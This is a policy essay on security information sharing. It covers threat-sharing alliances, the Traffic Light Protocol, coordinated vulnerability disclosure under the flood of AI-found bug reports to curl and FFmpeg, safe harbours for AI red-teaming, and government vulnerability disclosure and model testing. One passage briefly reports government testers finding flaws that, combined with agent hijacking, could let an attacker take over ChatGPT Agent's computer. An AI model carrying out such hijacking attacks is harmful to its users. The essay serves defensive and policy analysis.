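The Cyber Threat Alliance is a non-profit whose members are competing security companies. It too began with personal trust, with a handshake between two chief executives over coffee in 2014, according to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone*. When it became a formal organisation in 2017, it made sharing security information a condition of membership.

Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017) describes the original scoring, under which each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An indicator new to the Alliance earned 5 points, and each piece of context, such as the likely attacker or the industry under attack, earned 10. A member could reach the minimum with 2,000 new indicators without context or 286 with three pieces of context each, so the scoring favoured context over volume. The Alliance planned to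 refine the formula, so the present figures may differ.

The basic rule was still in force five years later. Jenkins (2022), who was the Alliance's chief analytic officer, explains in *Threat intelligence Sharing in Practice* that members who stay above the threshold can see everything the others have shared. He adds that the Alliance accepts no anonymous submissions, so members have to vouch for what they send. This is probably easier for security companies than for banks, because security companies mostly report attacks on their customers and leave out the victims' names. Being named as the source may even advertise their skill.

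Michael Daniel, the Alliance's chief executive, offers a reason why competitors accept the rule. In Palo Alto Networks' *The Challenge of Cybersecurity Frenemies and Collaboration*, he argues that almost nobody makes money by selling raw indicators, and that security companies compete on what they do with them. If he is right, a member gives up little of its advantage by sharing indicators. It would give up more by sharing, say, a new and cheaper method for making a model safer.

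The threshold addresses the free riding that Gordon and colleagues predicted. A member that stops contributing loses what the others provide, much as in the repeated game, and nobody has to guess whether it really has nothing to share. This works because a security company with many customers sees new attacks every day. Serious accidents and unrepaired zero-days are much rarer, so a quota for reporting them would not make sense.

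A quota also can't force members to share their best material. Jenkins acknowledges that no member shares everything. Some share only what they have seen at several customers, so that nobody can trace an attack to one victim, and ransomware samples are especially hard to share. Some useful facts also don't fit the scoring. During the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017, the members' analysts compared notes and quickly established that none of them had seen it arrive by email, while others were still looking for the emails. The absence of emails is not an indicator, so a formula that counts indicators would give no points for it.

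The Alliance relies on trust for more sensitive exchanges. Members show each other their research before they publish it, usually 24 to 72 hours ahead, and any recipient could spoil the arrangement by publishing first. Jenkins, in *Trust us, information sharing can work. Here’s how we’re doing it*, counts more than 215 reports shared this way since May 2018 and credits regular meetings where members get to know one another's skills. He is not a neutral source, but competitors would probably have stopped sharing if recipients had often published first. The practice continues, and Brown (2026) writes in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More* that his company, Trinity Cyber, receives unpublished research and contributes several thousand indicators a week.

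### The Traffic Light Protocol

Many organisations use the colours of the Traffic Light Protocol to label the information they share and show recipients how far they may pass it on. FIRST (2022), an international association of incident-response teams, maintains the standard, and the current version took effect in August 2022. According to CISA's *TLP 2.0 User Guide* (2023), the main changes were that CLEAR replaced WHITE and AMBER gained a stricter form.

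| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| RED | Only the people to whom the source gave it |
| AMBER+STRICT | People inside the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know |
| GREEN | The wider security community, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR | Anyone |

Members of FS-ISAC, the financial industry's group for sharing security information, can label a warning to limit who sees it. Suppose a member warns that thieves are exploiting a flaw in payment software. If it labels the warning RED, it has to specify the audience, and recipients can't pass the warning on, even to a colleague. AMBER lets a recipient alert its own security staff and any contractor that has a duty to keep the matter confidential. GREEN also lets it tell other companies and trusted government partners. FS-ISAC treats an unlabeled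 warning as AMBER. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* requires a recipient to get the sender's explicit permission before sharing a warning more widely than its label allows, for example with the software's maker.

The same colour can mean different things under different rules. FS-ISAC's 2022 rules allow AMBER information to go to contractors but not to clients in general, whereas the international standard allows sharing with clients who need to know. A security company used to the standard could accidentally pass a bank's confidential information to its own clients. FIRST makes the source responsible for checking that recipients understand the label and can follow it.

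The standard sets no penalty for a recipient who ignores the colour, so any penalty has to come from a contract or from the relationship between the parties. FS-ISAC's members agree to follow the colours, even after they leave. A member harmed by a leak can take the dispute to binding arbitration. But neither side may reveal the arbitration or its outcome unless both agree or the law requires it, so other members may never learn whom to avoid. Members face expulsion under the rules for antitrust breaches, such as discussing prices, but the rules do not specify expulsion for ignoring a colour.

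All of this depends on finding the culprit, which is hard when an alert has gone to thousands of people.

### Size and the limits of acquaintance

| | Size | Speed | Reciprocity | Penalty for betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FS-ISAC | More than 5,000 firms | Automatic feeds for indicators; staff check reports first | Voluntary | Private arbitration; expulsion stated only for antitrust breaches |
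| Conficker Working Group | About 12 leaders; at least 300 on the mailing list | New address lists every day | Expected among members, with no quota | No formal penalty; a damaged reputation |
| Cyber Threat Alliance | 12 members in 2017, more since | Members' databases updated every five minutes in 2017 | Compulsory minimum | Loss of access for sharing too little |
| Traffic Light Protocol | Anyone can use it | As fast as the message it labels | None | None in the standard itself |

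Penalties are weakest for leaks, which could do the most damage. A member that shares too little falls below the Alliance's threshold, but a member that leaks information can still meet it. In the Conficker group, some volunteers talked to journalists after agreeing not to. Others felt that they had broken a trust, but a member explained that the group could not force anyone to do anything, "because they'd quit".

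Small groups can manage without formal penalties because members know each other's history and would notice bad behaviour. That knowledge is harder to keep up as a group grows. In a group of twelve, all 66 pairs of members could plausibly have worked together, but a group of three hundred has 44,850 pairs, so most members must rely on someone else's judgement of most of the others.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. If, for illustration, each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking a secret, the chance that at least one leaks it is about 1% with 12 recipients, about 26% with 300, and over 99% with 5,000. A list of 300 would therefore exceed the 20% chance at which sharing a damaging secret stopped being worthwhile in the repeated game. More recipients can also make sharing more useful, so the limit on their number would vary by secret,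 but it is lower for the most damaging ones.

The Conficker group ran into this problem within two months. By late March its list had at least 300 members, many of them from national registries whose help it needed, and some members worried that the worm's author was reading it too. The group had already split into subgroups in the middle of the month and vetted people again for each one. That restored some trust, but many people, including some of the leaders, could no longer see the whole effort. The group could not have stayed small. "At some point you have to give information to those you don't trust," one member said, because nobody can choose whose computers get infected.

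Jenkins thinks permanent organisations can also help preserve working relationships when people change jobs, but he still calls trust difficult to scale. Daniel draws a more radical conclusion in SC Media's *For threat sharing to work, fewer organizations should do it*. The Alliance believes most organisations can neither produce nor use technical indicators, so asking all of them to exchange indicators adds recipients without adding much knowledge.

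A large group can have some of the advantages of a small one if members can limit who sees what they share. FS-ISAC invites its members to submit vulnerabilities that are not yet public, and the sender can use the RED label to restrict such a report to a named audience. The sender then uses the membership mainly as a pool of vetted firms from which to choose a few recipients.

### Money and membership in 2025 and 2026

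Bodies that depend on dues or members' contributions appear to have kept operating. The Cyber Threat Alliance was still admitting companies in November 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Alliance Welcomes Seceon as Newest Member* (Jarvis, 2026). *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) reports that the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure launched in May and that its biggest goal is to change how the United States plans for a major cyber crisis.

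The Multi-State ISAC, which serves American state and local governments, has had a much harder time. By mid-2026, the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs it, had lost its federal funding for the work. On 5 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to restore the funding and wrote to every state governor about local cyberdefence, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Warner unveils bill to restore cyber information-sharing program funding*.

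States could not easily make up the difference from their federal cyber grants, because the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which administers the grants, had barred them from spending the money on the ISAC's services. The agency relaxed the ban around the start of July, according to SC Media's *FEMA clarifies rules for cybersecurity grant funding* (2026). States could then buy individual services but not a bundled membership, because the agency said it could not tell whether the price of a bundle was reasonable. An undated announcement, the Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services*, says the grants can now pay for membership too, so the agency may have relaxed the ban further.

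That permission helps only if the grants are funded. Quinlan (2026) reports in *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO's congressional priorities* that in September 2026 the association of state technology chiefs made restoring the grant programme its top request to Congress. Nothing in these disputes suggests that members had stopped trusting the ISAC with their information. A large bank can pay dues that reflect its size, but a small town with one technician may drop out over a fee, and its neighbours then lose any warnings it would have sent.

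## How did software makers and independent researchers come to cooperate, and what has AI changed?

A sharing group can choose its members, but a researcher who finds a flaw in a program has to deal with whoever made it, often a stranger. The researcher knows how to attack the maker's customers, and the maker may call its lawyers or not answer.

### From lawsuits to deadlines

In the 1990s researchers often posted complete details of flaws on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, partly because software makers tended to ignore private reports. Attackers and users learned of the flaws at the same time, often before a fix existed. Some makers responded with legal threats. In 2005 Michael Lynn had just presented a way to take over Cisco's routers at a security conference when the network equipment maker went to court to stop him from spreading the details.

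Suing researchers did not fix the flaws they found, and publishing flaws immediately put pressure on makers but also put their users at risk. Coordinated disclosure gradually became the norm because it gave makers time to fix a flaw and gave researchers a promise of eventual publication. When a flaw affects many makers, they must also coordinate with one another. Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, counts Dan Kaminsky's 2008 discovery of a weakness in the internet's address system as the first such case.

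How long researchers should wait before publishing a flaw remained contentious. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days in widely used software, gave makers 90 days to fix a flaw and then published it, whether or not they had finished. It published Apple and Microsoft flaws in this way, and after the resulting controversy it allowed up to 14 more days to makers that had already scheduled a fix, according to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015). Willis (2021) announced that the team would keep the 90-day deadline but, when a maker met it, would wait until 30 days after the fix to publish the details. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, for example, if a maker released a fix on day 47, the details came out on day 77.

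### What each side risks

curl, a free tool and code library for moving data over the internet, has many billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described how the team handles a report in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025). A researcher submits the report through a private channel. The security team, seven people at the time, tests the claim and asks questions. It dismisses most reports and moves ordinary bugs to a public list. If the flaw is a real vulnerability, the team and the researcher agree on its severity and work out a first patch. The project finally releases the fix and publishes an advisory with a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability.

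| Step | What the finder risks | What the maker risks | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Legal action for having tested the software | A demand for money, or a leak | A safe harbour with written rules |
| Confirmation | The maker denies the flaw or gives no credit | Wasted time on a false report | A demonstration that triggers the flaw; a bounty for valid reports only |
| Deadline | The maker stalls | Publication before a fix is ready | A date that both know from the start, with short extensions |
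| Patch | The fix misses part of the problem | A hurried fix breaks something else | Joint testing; a suggested patch from the finder |
| Publication | Blame for attacks that follow | Attacks on users who have not updated | A delay between the fix and the full details |

A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow stated rules. When a software maker gives one, it binds only that maker, so a prosecutor or another company could still take legal action.

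The deadline lets the two sides cooperate with less trust. The finder does not have to trust the maker to hurry, because the flaw will become public anyway. The maker still has to trust the finder to wait until the date, but does not have to guess how long the finder will stay quiet. The deadline works badly if the maker has nobody to write the fix.

A bug bounty, a reward for reporting valid flaws, gives researchers a lawful alternative to selling what they find to attackers. It also rewards guessing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bounty pays $1,000 and a careless report has a 1% chance of being right. Sending the report earns $10 on average, which is a good return if an AI model can write it for $1. A hundred such reports would contain about one real flaw, and at two hours per report, maintainers would spend 200 hours checking them.

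### curl ends its bounty, and the reports improve

By January 2026 the share of reports to curl that described a real vulnerability had fallen from over 15% to under 5%, according to *curl возобновляет приём отчётов об уязвимостях после месячного перерыва* (2026), a report on the Russian site Linux.org.ru. Many reports described functions that did not exist or crashes that never happened. According to LWN, a news site for Linux developers, curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned some, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026.

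Reports of that kind had practically disappeared by spring, as Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026). curl's experience can't show how much ending the bounty helped, because the models were also getting better. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

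Accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle, because nobody can dismiss them at a glance. In September 2025 curl was receiving three or four reports a week. During one stretch of October 2026 it received about ten a day, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. Stenberg told a conference that month, in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), that assessing each report takes hours to days, while fixing a confirmed flaw is usually quick. Even at four hours each, seventy reports a week would keep seven people busy full time.

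The curl team took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports and asked researchers to hold their findings until August. From 26 October, it began requiring people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, admits that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit those flaws, but hopes that outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes. The team keeps only high and critical flaws private, and over 90% of submissions in recent years fell below that level.

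curl considered dismissing the least serious flaws instead, but the CVE system has an appeals process, so someone else could issue the number if curl refused. A finder can therefore create work for a project that the project has no power to decline.

### Where the reports pile up

Anthropic's figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, show the same problem across hundreds of projects. The company published its first results on 22 May 2026 and has kept a public dashboard since then. The table's May column covers only high- and critical-severity findings, while the November column covers all severities, so the difference between them does not measure growth.

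| Stage | Serious findings, 22 May 2026 | All findings, 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by a model | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked before reporting, mostly by outside firms | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | About 530 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | Not given | 3,635 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had patched only 75 serious bugs. Most reports were still within their 90-day window, some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers had too much to do. Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average.

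By November, the first reason could no longer explain most of the shortfall. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity counted 1,596 reports of all severities that had reached maintainers by late May. By 2 November, all of them were more than five months old. Even if all 629 known patches had been for these reports, about 60% of the reports would still have been open. Accounting for unannounced fixes and duplicate reports, which Anthropic has been removing from its totals, would reduce that share, but probably not to a small number.

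Earlier stages also have backlogs. By November, more than 31,000 candidates had received no outside review. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 as valid, but only 1,862 of those had gone on to maintainers by that route. Some of the rest were duplicates or bugs that maintainers would not want to fix, and Anthropic says others were held up by limited capacity. Hiring more reviewers would therefore only lengthen the next queue unless maintainers could also take more reports.

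The company sent the other 3,225 reports to maintainers without the outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything at once. These made up 63% of all the reports maintainers received, and the 94.2% validity rate does not apply to them.

Stenberg describes one such batch in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). OSS Scanner is a free Anthropic service that scans a project's code and sends the results without human review. On 5 November it sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. The maintainers agreed that 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed 36 as ordinary bugs and 3 as not bugs. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

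Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to something worth fixing, but only 11% described a vulnerability. This shows how much "valid" can depend on who is judging. A security firm can confirm that code misbehaves under an unusual combination of settings, but the maintainers know whether anybody uses that combination. The result is not a direct test of the outside firms' accuracy, because they had not seen these reports and curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability.

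### Who should repair volunteers' code?

Chrome, Firefox and YouTube use FFmpeg, a free program for processing video. In 2025, the volunteers who maintain it quarreled publicly with Google over bug reports. Google's AI agent Big Sleep had found a flaw in FFmpeg's code for decoding the video in *Rebel Assault II*, a 1995 computer game. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* reports that the flaw affected the game's first 10 to 20 frames. The volunteers fixed it but told Google to fund them or stop sending bug reports, according to Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google*.

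They also objected to a new Google rule. Since July 2025, Project Zero and Big Sleep had publicly announced each report within about a week of making it, naming the project and the date the 90 days would run out. Willis (2025) explained that the announcements left out technical details, so they gave attackers little help. But the public could see that a named group of volunteers had an unrepaired flaw in its software and a deadline it had never agreed to.

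The volunteers point out that Google earns money from products that contain FFmpeg. Google also controls the pace, because it can generate reports with far less effort than volunteers need to process them. On the project's mailing list, Michael, an FFmpeg developer, wrote that a continuous stream of security issues, some from Big Sleep, had helped delay version 8.0. A company that can build a model to find flaws can presumably also use it to write fixes, or pay someone to do so.

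On the other side, the flaw is in the code whether or not Google reports it, and an attacker could find it with a similar tool. A private report gives the project a chance to act first. Stenberg has as much reason as anyone to resent the flood of reports, but he thinks ignoring real flaws because AI found them would betray curl's users. He also thinks other people would probably have reported the same problems if curl had not asked Anthropic to scan its code. On this view, the finder has already given the project something companies pay security firms a lot for.

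That argument justifies sending a report, but not sending 45 at once or setting a date after which the finder will publish. The finder chooses to do those things, so it should be responsible for their effects. Maintainers have no general legal duty to repair code they give away, as Stenberg points out. Some of curl's developers do sell support, though, and owe those customers secure releases. Only the maintainers can judge whether a patch fits the rest of the program, so a finder can't do all of the repair work even if it wants to.

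Supplying patches may also help less than expected. Some of the patches in curl's batch were almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human work, and 11 of the 41 real problems were still open 13 days later. Curl's maintainers spend most of their time on reports deciding what each one means. A finder could save more of that time by sending a short explanation and an honest severity rating, and by having someone who knows the project check the report first. Funding could pay for these reviewers. Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse that the White House launched in 2026, is also meant to validate findings, but validation alone would not provide anyone to fix them.

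Anthropic accepts part of this responsibility. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, it generally sends findings that a person has confirmed, includes a suggested patch where it has one, and tries to agree on a pace before sending many findings to one project. It usually defers to the maintainers on severity. It has also partnered with Alpha-Omega, an open-source security project that will help maintainers sort through reports, and it offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to its models. But *OSS Scanner* describes Anthropic's scanning service as built for projects that already keep up with serious reports, so projects with the least spare capacity can benefit from it least.

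Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster than open-source projects. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, and business customers patched over 2,100 in three weeks using another of Anthropic's models. Anthropic says this is largely because these companies repair their own software, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure. The comparison doesn't account for how serious the flaws were, but it supports the volunteers' claim that a shortage of people is slowing their work.

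### Less time to fix more flaws

Despite the backlog, the finders are shortening their deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw a fixed time after reporting it. That time is 90 days for now and will fall to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Three days later, Anthropic announced that for reports sent from January 2027, it would cut its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and 45 for others (*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, 2026). The cut does not apply to findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner.

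Both argue that a flaw no longer stays secret for long, because other people's models can find it too. Suppose an attacker has a 0.1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw. The chance that the attacker finds it within 90 days is then about 9%. If better models raise the daily chance to 1%, the 90-day chance becomes about 60%, and a fix within 30 days would bring it down to 26%. This reduction comes entirely from the earlier fix. If the maintainers still need 90 days, publishing on day 30 reveals the flaw to every attacker 60 days before it is fixed.

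A single maintainer who receives ten serious reports on the same day and needs two weeks to fix each can finish six within a 90-day deadline, but only two within a 30-day deadline. Anthropic has promised to agree on a pace with maintainers, which should prevent the worst cases, but it can't control what other finders send.

The makers that Project Zero consulted raised similar concerns. They said some makers might fix the flaws with the nearest deadline before more dangerous ones, and those that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. Silvanovich says the gradual schedule responds to their concerns. Google has also removed most of the allowances it added in earlier years, including the extra 30 days after a fix. Silvanovich argues that AI models can now work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that withholding the details mainly creates a false sense of secrecy. Makers still benefit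 from finishing early, because a fix on day 5 of a 90-day window leaves users 85 days to install it before Google publishes the details.

Google and Anthropic disagree about whether less severe flaws should have longer deadlines. Google applies one deadline to everything it reports because it considers a minor flaw as likely to be found as a major one. Anthropic gives minor flaws more time so that maintainers can deal with the most harmful ones first. Google's rule is simpler to automate. Google's Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, and it no longer has time to negotiate over each one. It still makes rare exceptions, as it did for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer chips.

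For a deadline to work, the finder must also keep to it. Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, noticed in June that ten of Anthropic's findings had passed the 90-day limit without publication and that 168 more would do so within a month. In November Anthropic acknowledged that it still held serious findings past their deadline, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. The extension probably spared some users from attack, but it also gave other maintainers reason to think the next deadline might slip too.

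### Protection for people who test AI models

Researchers can look for flaws in a copy of curl on their own computers, but to look for jailbreaks in a commercial AI model they have to use the developer's service. Their work there looks much like misuse and may break the terms of use, and the developer can close their accounts without going to court.

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two protections in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. A legal safe harbour would commit developers not to sue people who test models in good faith and follow the rules of vulnerability disclosure. A technical safe harbour would protect these testers from losing their accounts, for example by having independent reviewers decide who qualifies. Longpre and colleagues argued that developers' own research access programmes were no substitute, since a company could favour researchers it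 expected to be friendly.

Progress since then has come mostly through voluntary promises. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI testing that its customers can adopt. American law has changed less. The Justice Department had already told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main computer crime law, but that policy does not stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. In October 2024 the Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI testers from the ban on bypassing digital locks, largely because it thought their difficulties came from the platforms' control of access rather than from the ban.

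Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to take all good-faith reports seriously and evaluate them promptly. In its bug bounty terms, it supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even that a flaw exists until it gives written permission. When Anthropic finds a flaw in other people's software, it normally gives the maker a disclosure deadline. More caution may be justified with jailbreaks, which developers find hard to fix completely. But outside testers who have to wait for the company's permission lack the protection against stalling that made coordinated disclosure acceptable to researchers.

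## When are companies willing to tell a government what they know?

A government that learns of a flaw can warn every hospital, bank and water company in the country, but it can also use the flaw to spy. Large states employ some people to defend networks and others to break into them, and both groups want to know about the same zero-days. A company that reports a flaw to a government therefore has to consider whether the government would rather leave it unrepaired.

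### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US National Security Agency (NSA) protects government systems and also collects foreign intelligence. It found a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software and wrote an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Former officials told The Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and gained a great deal of intelligence from it. Microsoft did not know about the flaw, so it could not fix it.

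A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers then got hold of NSA hacking tools and began releasing them in August 2016. According to the same newspaper, the NSA told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May, attackers used it to spread WannaCry, ransomware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted about a third of the health service trusts in England. The US and British governments later blamed North Korea for the attack.

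Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the NSA's loss of the exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles and urged governments to report flaws to makers instead of stockpiling them. Others were also at fault. Organisations had 59 days to install the fix before WannaCry struck, and Microsoft at first supplied it for old systems such as Windows XP only to customers who paid for extended support. But because the NSA had left a dangerous flaw unreported for years and then lost control of the exploit, software makers had reason to doubt both whether it cared about their customers and whether it could keep a secret.

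### How the United States decides whether to disclose

American agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose the flaws they know about. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision. Some version of the process has existed since 2010, but the White House did not publish a full charter until November 2017, six months after WannaCry. The NSA serves as the secretariat for the process.

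| Step | What happens | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | An agency with a newly discovered flaw that is not publicly known recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| Notice | The secretariat alerts the other agencies | One business day |
| Claims | Agencies with a stake say whether they agree | Five business days |
| Discussion | If they disagree, their experts look for a compromise | Seven business days |
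| Decision | A review board of ten departments and agencies seeks consensus, and votes if it finds none | The board meets monthly |
| Appeal | An agency that disputes the result can take it to the National Security Council | None fixed |
| Disclosure | The government tells the maker, if that was the decision | Seven business days, where possible |

The board weighs how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is to spies, soldiers and police. It also considers how much relations with industry would suffer if companies learned that the government had known about the flaw. Its members include the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security, the CIA and the Department of Defense. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it reconsiders the decision every year.

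The charter's exceptions can keep a flaw out of the normal process if it involves sensitive operations or an agreement with a foreign partner or private supplier. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into a dead terrorist's iPhone, then said it could not submit the method for review because it had not bought the technical details. An agency can therefore avoid the process by paying to use a flaw without buying the details of how it works.

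Another exception should help companies that report a flaw so that its maker can fix it. Flaws that come from security research or incident response do not go before the board if someone intends to disclose them quickly. But the exception only concerns how promptly the maker is told, and does not guarantee that no intelligence agency will use the flaw in the meantime.

Outsiders can check little of what the US government does with the software flaws it knows about. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence later reported that the government had disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but not how many it had kept. Neither number shows how dangerous the undisclosed flaws were. The flaw that EternalBlue exploited could easily have been among the less than 9% that the NSA had not disclosed.

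The case for keeping a flaw secret also depends on nobody else finding it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile of zero-days in a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using other data, put the yearly rate of rediscovery at 15–20%. A constant yearly rate of 5.7% gives a 25% chance that someone else finds the flaw within five years, and a rate of 17% gives a 61% chance. Both estimates predate AI models that find thousands of flaws. A secret flaw is now less likely to stay secret, so the reasoning that led Google and Anthropic to shorten their deadlines also applies to intelligence agencies.

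### China's 48-hour rule

Since 1 September 2021, Chinese law has required makers of software and network equipment to report flaws in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of them. The ministry will therefore often hear of a flaw before a fix exists. The rule also forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker.

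*Sleight of Hand* (2023), a study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares the reports with other government bodies. Some reach organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, a Chinese intelligence service, according to the study. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule might explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. That is hard to prove, because the hackers could have found the flaws themselves, and investigators may have become better at detecting their use.

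The best-known penalty followed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used by an enormous number of programs. An engineer at Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese company, reported it privately to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, on 24 November 2021. The public learned of it about two weeks later. In December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a threat-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

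The engineer had followed the standards of coordinated disclosure. Telling Apache was also legal under the Chinese rule, since Apache makes the software. The 48-hour duty applies to makers, and Alibaba Cloud had not written Log4j, so its obligation may have come from the partnership or from its own products that contained Log4j. In either case, other Chinese companies learned not to tell the ministry last, and foreign maintainers learned that the Chinese state may soon have any flaw a Chinese researcher reports to them.

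A legal duty can therefore produce reports without producing trust. American and British arrangements for AI have mostly relied on consent.

### Lending a model to a state institute

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, test their major new models before and after release. The government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not cover all frontier developers and did not provide for the public to see the results. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models on a similar voluntary basis.

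A company usually gives the testers access to a model on its own servers, so it does not have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. It may also supply a version without safeguards, as OpenAI did for the British tests of Astra, and confidential documents on how the safeguards work. The company sees the results first. The public may get a joint report, such as those the two institutes published on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model in late 2024, or a few paragraphs in the company's own release documents.

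Developers have received useful information in return. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could have taken over the computer it was using, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. These are the company's own accounts of tests that went well for it, but they describe specific problems it would otherwise have had to find itself.

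A testing body that relies on voluntary access has a reason to avoid embarrassing the companies that grant it. In September 2025, CAISI published a long and critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it could download without asking anyone. Readers cannot tell whether CAISI would write as freely about a company that could withhold its next model.

### What the institutes keep from one another

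State institutes' dependence on companies for information also limits what they can tell each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network*, gives two main reasons for holding back. A company may stop sharing secrets with its own government if they are passed on to many others. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely, and a leak could help a rival state catch up or help criminals misuse a model.

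She proposes asking whether a piece of information is proprietary or sensitive, and whether a leak would advance AI capabilities or endanger national security. If both answers are no, the institute should share the information by default. If either is clearly yes, the institute should not share it with the whole network, though it might still tell a close ally. Each remaining case needs a separate decision.

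| Share by default | Decide case by case | Withhold from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for testing and managing risk | Results of tests, once the model is public | Results of tests before the model is public |
| Definitions of an AI incident | Detailed methods for drawing out dangerous abilities | Detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies |
| Software for running tests | Forecasts of future capabilities | Access to unreleased models; weights and training secrets |

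Thurnherr offers this scheme as provisional, and it does not describe what the institutes actually do. Under it, a country without a frontier developer would learn about a model with dangerous cyber capabilities only after release, when attackers can already use it. Withholding the information keeps the source willing to report, but it harms defenders who had no say in the decision. She also notes that the balance would change if the law compelled companies to share, because an institute would then have less to fear from losing their goodwill.

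### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order that gave the security agencies a more central role in American model testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), calls for a classified way of measuring models' cyber skills. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. NIST, the home of CAISI, has only a consulting role.

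The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model still in development would count as covered;
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners;
3. help the government choose which partners get the model early.

The 30 days come before a restricted release like the one Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, so officials could see a model before the companies that must defend against it do. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for new models.

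Under the order, developers would get promises of confidentiality, intellectual property protection, and limits on use and insider risk, but the order does not spell any of these out. By its terms, it also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the United States. A developer that wanted a binding promise would need a separate agreement, and the value of its cooperation would depend on how that agreement was drafted.

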